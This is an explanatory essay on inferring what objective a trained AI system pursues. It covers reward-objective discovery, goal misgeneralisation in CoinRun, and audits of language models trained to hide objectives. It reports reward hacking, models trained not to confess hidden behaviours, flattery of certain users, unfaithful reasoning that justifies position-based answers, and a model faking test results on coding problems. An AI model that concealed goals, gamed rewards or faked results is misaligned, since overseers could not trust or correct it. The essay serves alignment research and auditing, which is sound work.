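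Chen and colleagues tested Obj-Disco on models from the Llama and Qwen families, using artificial rewards made of three known objectives and existing reward models whose objectives nobody had listed. Their main measure, Model-Fit, is the true reward of a new model trained on the discovered objectives, divided by the true reward of the original fine-tuned model. Obj-Disco was the only method that consistently scored above 90%, though asking a language model for a list of objectives sometimes came close.

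Model-Fit measures whether the discovered objectives lead to similar results in training, not what share of the objectives the method has found. A wrong objective can therefore score above 90% if it usually coincides with the right one. In the customer example, the fine-tuned model earns an average reward of 0.945. The reference model already earns 0.70 without any training, so its Model-Fit would be 74%. Suppose we wrongly inferred a reward of 1 for replies that are both polite and long, and 0 for all others. A model trained on that reward, also with β = 0.5, would write long replies 93.8% of the time, which gives a Model-Fit of 99%.

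Chen and colleagues also showed people a reply from the original fine-tuned model and asked them to choose the most similar of four other replies. Participants picked the reply from the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the model trained on objectives obtained by simply asking a language model, and 20.6% for the model before fine-tuning. Random choice would give 25%, so the difference is real, but it is much smaller than a reader might expect from "over 90%".

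In 58.8% of 34 trials with a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness, Obj-Disco listed at least one objective that a judge model considered misaligned, such as being more permissive in discussing illegal or unethical acts. Simply asking a language model never did so, and using a fixed list of 15 objectives did so in 44.1% of trials. The intermediate checkpoints seem to help. The full method found the important misaligned behaviour in three of four trials, while a version given only the first and last models found it in one of four.

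In Chen and colleagues' example, permissiveness has a weight of 0.08, compared with 0.35 for specific and clear advice and 0.27 for length. The positive weight could mean that the reward model rewards permissiveness itself, or that permissive replies tend to have some other property that it rewards and the list omits. To test this, one could write pairs of replies that differ only in permissiveness and score them with the reward model.

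Obj-Disco is therefore mainly useful for explaining a reward to someone who already has it. Chen and colleagues mention an extension to supervised fine-tuning, but the main method requires an explicit reward signal. An outside auditor usually has neither the reward model nor the checkpoints. An auditor with the weights of the fine-tuned and reference models could run the same greedy search using the log-ratio of their probabilities instead of the reward's scores. The resulting list would describe the implicit reward, including any errors from incomplete training or sensitivity to wording.

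## Does an inferred objective predict behaviour in new situations?

Someone who infers a model's objective usually wants to predict what the model will do in situations the data don't cover. But two objectives can imply the same behaviour throughout the data and different behaviour elsewhere.

Suppose the company's staff choose replies from a library in which every long template contains an apology and no short one does. If "long" has weight a and "apology" has weight b, a long reply is worth a + b more than an equally polite short one, so the recorded replies determine only the sum, a + b = 0.847. Now suppose the company adds long templates without an apology and short ones with an apology. When soft-optimal staff choose between one of each that are equally polite, they pick the long reply with probability σ(a − b).

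| Weight on length | Weight on apology | Long replies with the old library | Choose "long, no apology" over "short, apology" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.847 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.424 | 0.424 | 70% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.847 | 70% | 30% |

All three rows have the same feature averages and the same likelihood on the old library, however many replies we record. Weights of 2 and −1.153 would fit equally well and give a prediction of 96%.

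### The coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the reward it was trained on. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations. The best-known one uses CoinRun, a simple platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, which is the only reward in the game.

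In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then moved it to random reachable places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

Counting coins makes this failure look smaller than it is, because an agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that picked at random among three rightward moves. The agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

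A little variety in training removes much of the ambiguity. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, agents went for the coin far more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. In the template example, a few recorded choices between a long reply without an apology and a short one with an apology would also remove much of the ambiguity.

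An agent can also learn to pursue a means to the reward instead of the reward itself. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

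### Was the agent pursuing anything?

An agent that scores badly in a new situation may be pursuing the wrong goal or no goal at all. To tell which, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path. One is a mixture of goal-seeking agents, each with its own reward. They suggest modelling these agents as soft-optimal, as in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The other is a mixture of "devices", which are policies with no goal. If the goal-seeking mixture gives the path a higher probability and the agent still scores badly, they count it as goal misgeneralisation.

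They computed this in a small grid world where the goal could be any open square. One policy walked to the place where the goal had been during training. Its path had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the goal-seeking mixture and 30 under the devices, so the goal-seeking explanation fit much better. Another policy had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved. Its negative log-probabilities were 72 and 69, which slightly favour the devices.

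*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes a similar check with less work, by scoring failed agents on the proxy goal they seem to pursue. Both checks need data from the new situation, so they can diagnose a failure but can't predict one.

The inferred goal may still be ambiguous. "Move right" and "go to the wall" both explain the CoinRun agent's behaviour. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which supports "move right".

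### Training objectives and learned objectives

Hubinger and colleagues would call the coin the base objective. The agent learned to pursue something else that earned the same reward in training. They call a system "robustly aligned" if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective across distributions, and "pseudo-aligned" if the two agree only on past training data. They compare this to evolution, which selects organisms for passing on their genes. Human brains pursue other aims, which is why some people decide not to have children.

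If a system searches for actions that score well on a stored criterion, it computes its behaviour from that criterion in new situations too. Knowing the criterion should therefore predict its behaviour better than knowing the training reward or a utility function fitted to past behaviour. However, Hubinger and colleagues note that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

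The CoinRun experiment doesn't show whether the agent searches, because an agent could run to the right with or without searching. Langosco and colleagues say that their results don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

### When the answer is always A

Language models show the same ambiguity. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was therefore accurate for every training question, but the models learned to choose answers by their position, and their behaviour also shifted on data from outside the training set.

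Asking the model for its reasons may not expose the problem. The same paper describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that every answer was A. The models then wrote reasoning that justified A without mentioning the pattern, and accuracy fell by up to 36%.

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists this effect alongside goal misgeneralisation as a form of unintended generalisation. The parallel is only partial, because the coin was the right thing to reward, whereas here the training examples were already bad and the surprise was how widely they affected the model's behaviour.

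### Assume ignorance, or trust the network's biases?

The training data is consistent with both "coin" and "right" as the objective, so any prediction needs an assumption about how networks generalise. Alignment researchers disagree about which assumption to make.

Some arguments about how a model will behave in new situations start from maximum ignorance. Many objectives agree with the training objective on the training data, and if we know nothing else, we should treat them all as equally likely. Defenders of this view present it as a starting point, to which evidence adds constraints. Anyone who finds the resulting predictions absurd must be relying on a further assumption about training and ought to state it.

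Critics reply that the principle leads to false conclusions. Most possible utility functions are highest in a universe without people, perhaps one filled with thin gas. Someone who assumed maximum ignorance about human beings before meeting any would have confidently predicted that they don't want to survive. The principle also implies that learning is impossible. Suppose a network faces ten new situations with two options each. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of choices, all compatible with the training data. If they are equally likely, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen, and seeing nine of the choices doesn't help predict the tenth. Such a network would classify new photographs no better than chance, but real networks do better.

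The critics are right that ignorance at this level is untenable. "Maximum ignorance" is also less neutral than it sounds because, like "uniform" in the customer replies, it is ambiguous. It could mean treating all combinations of choices as equally likely, which rules out learning, or treating all weights on "long" and "apology" as equally likely, which allows it.

The opposing view is that networks have inductive biases, meaning that their architecture and training favour some rules over others that fit equally well. In the template example, suppose the network's input encodes an apology as 2 and length as 1. Gradient descent from zero changes each weight in proportion to its input, and the input then multiplies the weight again, so the apology ends up with four times as much utility as length. The 0.847 splits into 0.678 for the apology and 0.169 for length, which the feature averages would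 not reveal. The predicted probability of choosing the long reply without an apology is then 38%.

We can know that a model has biases without knowing which features they favour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In more recent maze experiments, described next, shape usually mattered more than colour.

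An inductive bias can also favour the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended objective or provide more frequent feedback. So someone could accept all the critics' claims about inductive biases and still expect goals to misgeneralise.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether these biases are regular enough to predict. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and gave some agents a second stage of training with a different object. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, with 100 attempts for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

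The agents' behaviour was close to soft-optimal rather than erratic, even though training never involved most of these choices. Brown and Young scored each object with the Bradley–Terry model, which DPO also applies to people's choices. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

This is evidence that individual choices can be predicted, because they are related to each other. It isn't yet evidence that training determines the scores, because an agent with randomly generated scores would pass the same test.

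Their other result addresses that by predicting an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It uses a small model in which each feature has a value and a salience. The salience sets how fast training changes the value. In a simplified version, training on one object divides the object's value among its features in proportion to their squared salience. If shape has a salience of 2 and colour has a salience of 1, an agent trained on a red cross values "cross" at 0.8 and "red" at 0.2, on a scale where the goal of a completed stage is worth 1. The template example has the same four-to-one split.

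The agent next trains on a black cross. "Cross" is already worth 0.8, so only 0.2 remains to be learned, and training again splits it four to one.

| Training | Cross | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Black cross | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

With these invented saliences, the agent in the last row would value a red cross at 1.16 and a black cross at 1.00, so it would prefer its old goal to its latest one. Brown and Young observed both underlying effects in real agents. Values from the first stage persisted, and a feature the agent already valued kept it from valuing new ones.

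The full model uses 57 shared numbers for 298 agents, each with 4.8 million parameters. It predicted agents it wasn't fitted to, and a version fitted only to one-stage agents also predicted two-stage ones. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order matters less than the example might suggest.

For these agents, assuming ignorance would discard a lot of usable information. However, the setting is favourable to prediction. Brown and Young designed the objects, so they knew which features to use, and they had many similar agents to estimate the saliences from. They also used a single architecture, with one random seed per agent. Nobody has a comparable list of features for a language model.

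### Looking for the goal inside the network

Another reply to the original objection is that researchers can examine the network's representations as well as its behaviour. The network may represent two goals differently even if they lead to the same behaviour in training.

An internal value predicts a model's behaviour only if it causes the model's choices, as an early example from CoinRun shows. The agent was trained with a method that uses two parts, an "actor" that chooses the moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward will follow. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. In levels with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked just in front of the wall, but the actor carried on through it. Someone who took the critic's estimates for the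 agent's goal would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

### Audits for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors can find an objective that a developer has hidden. They trained a language model to exploit the 52 biases of a reward model, and then trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

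Besides ordinary conversation, the tools included the sparse autoencoder, which describes a network's internal activations as combinations of features that people can try to interpret. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), teams identified the objective by inspecting which of these features were active. Marks and colleagues also introduced a method that needs no access to the network's internals, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Even tens of researcher-hours on the audit weren't enough for every team, according to *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026).

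Three successes in four attempts on one model are limited evidence about which tools work. AuditBench replaces the human teams with an investigator, a language model that can repeat the audit many times. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for one country's interests, and trained them not to confess. The investigator made 16 attempts per model with each tool. An attempt counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

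| What the investigator had in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied samples of the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's reply must continue | 51.6% |
| Activations shifted towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the network's internals. Tools that do were useful only for some models. Five of them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the hidden behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession. With stronger training against confession, they lowered the rate by between 3 and 4 percentage points.

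How a model was trained affected the investigator's success more than most of the tools did. Averaged over tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups have the same 14 behaviours. These rates concern behaviours rather than goals, and a model may flatter everyone without representing flattery as a goal.

In one case where such tools succeeded, a group of models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When forced to write the user's message, the models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and this clue led the investigator to the right question. The invented users resemble the models' training data and don't reveal an aim.

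### Reading the average change in activations

If a model before fine-tuning is available, researchers can compare its activations with those of the fine-tuned model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their fine-tuning data ranged from false facts about baking to risky financial advice. The method has four steps:

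1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts, which have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and record the activations in the middle layer.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences at each position.
3. Translate the average into words. The "logit lens" passes it straight to the output layer. "Patchscope" inserts it into a short prompt that asks the model to repeat a token.
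4. Add a multiple of the average to the activations while the fine-tuned model answers ordinary questions, and see how its answers change.

An average activation is a feature statistic, so the result is the difference between two models' feature statistics on the same text. Depending on the models, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens that Patchscope decoded from this difference were relevant to the fine-tuning subject. When a steered model fine-tuned on risky financial advice was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling risk and high-growth stocks.

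Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an investigator based on GPT-5, which had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning.

| Investigator | Broad purpose identified | High grade (4 or 5 out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| With activation differences, 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Without them, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

### A goal, or the fine-tuning data?

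Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by shifting towards cakes, whatever text it is reading.

They tested this by restoring the original model's activations only along the direction of the average difference. The fine-tuned model then predicted its fine-tuning data worse. On ordinary text, two of the three models predicted better, as expected if the shift helps only on the fine-tuning subject. The third model's internal representations had changed too much for a clear answer.

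Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data also weakened the trace. One unrelated document for every ten on the subject weakened it substantially. With equal amounts of each, the investigator's average grade never rose above 2. In one of the three small models, belief in the false facts declined along with the trace. In the other two, belief declined much less, so a model can keep most of what it learned while the trace fades. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

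Minder and colleagues tested one exception, a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning. Its activation differences produced the word "cat", which never appeared in the training data, so the trace can't be a copy of the subject matter. But this is a single model, and a general shift towards cats would explain the result without a represented goal.

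Follow-up work has improved the readings without changing this picture much. Kocher and colleagues compare the two models' output scores instead of their activations. For each position in ordinary text, they list the tokens whose scores rose most, then count how often each token makes the list. A token's rise in score equals the log-ratio behind the implicit reward, up to a scale factor and a constant that depends on the context. Their method found more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every ratio of unrelated text to fine-tuning data they tried, including two to one. On models with many injected biases, it found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

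Some of what such methods find is plainly not a goal. In a model trained on false facts about baking and about comments in computer code, a method for sorting tokens into groups produced one group about cakes, one about code, and one that consisted almost entirely of capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. The method in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which describes activation differences in sentences, had a similar problem. It named the secret word for most models trained on a word-guessing game, but did less well than the older method on emergent misalignment, possibly because its descriptions emphasised the format of the data over the subject.

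The most serious challenge comes from Szablewski and colleagues, who used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed the quirk about equally often, but the internal tools still worked much better on some versions than on others. The tools often worked worst when the quirk was part of the model's normal preference training, which is closer to how real models acquire unwanted behaviour. Quirks copied from one model to another through the first model's outputs were much harder still to find. An auditor's failure to find a quirk is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

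### How much depends on the dictionary?

Tools for looking inside a network also have to describe what they find using some list of features. A sparse autoencoder learns its list, or dictionary, from examples. Each entry is a direction in the space of activations, and training favours descriptions that use few entries at a time. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models so that researchers can compare the models entry by entry. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts this method for narrow fine-tuning.

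Several dictionaries can fit the same activations. Suppose fine-tuning on customer replies adds 1 to the activation along a "polite" direction and 1 along a "long" direction at right angles to it. The change is exactly one unit of each in a dictionary with those two entries, and exactly √2 (about 1.41) units of "polite and long" in a dictionary with an entry halfway between them. An auditor using the first dictionary would report two separate values and an auditor using the second would report a single combined one, just as the two-feature and three-feature models of the replies differed on length.

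Results with sparse autoencoders have varied accordingly. The autoencoders helped teams in the 2025 audit, but Szablewski and colleagues got "little valid signal" from them and left them out of their main results. In AuditBench they gave little benefit overall but helped a lot with one model that was subtly hostile to AI regulation. The investigator identified that behaviour in 8 of 16 attempts with the autoencoder, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. These studies also differed in their models, hidden behaviours and investigators, so we can't tell from them how much of the variation is due to the dictionary.

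Activation differences can be analysed without a learned dictionary, but translating them into tokens limits the description to the model's vocabulary, which has a token for "cake" but none for "agree with the user even when the user is wrong". The logit lens also assumes that a middle layer represents information the same way as the output layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) relaxes this assumption by first estimating how a change in the middle layer would affect the final one.

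Even a relevant feature is only a clue. One AuditBench model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The autoencoder had features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which were closely related to this behaviour. But the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested whether the model would fake a solution.
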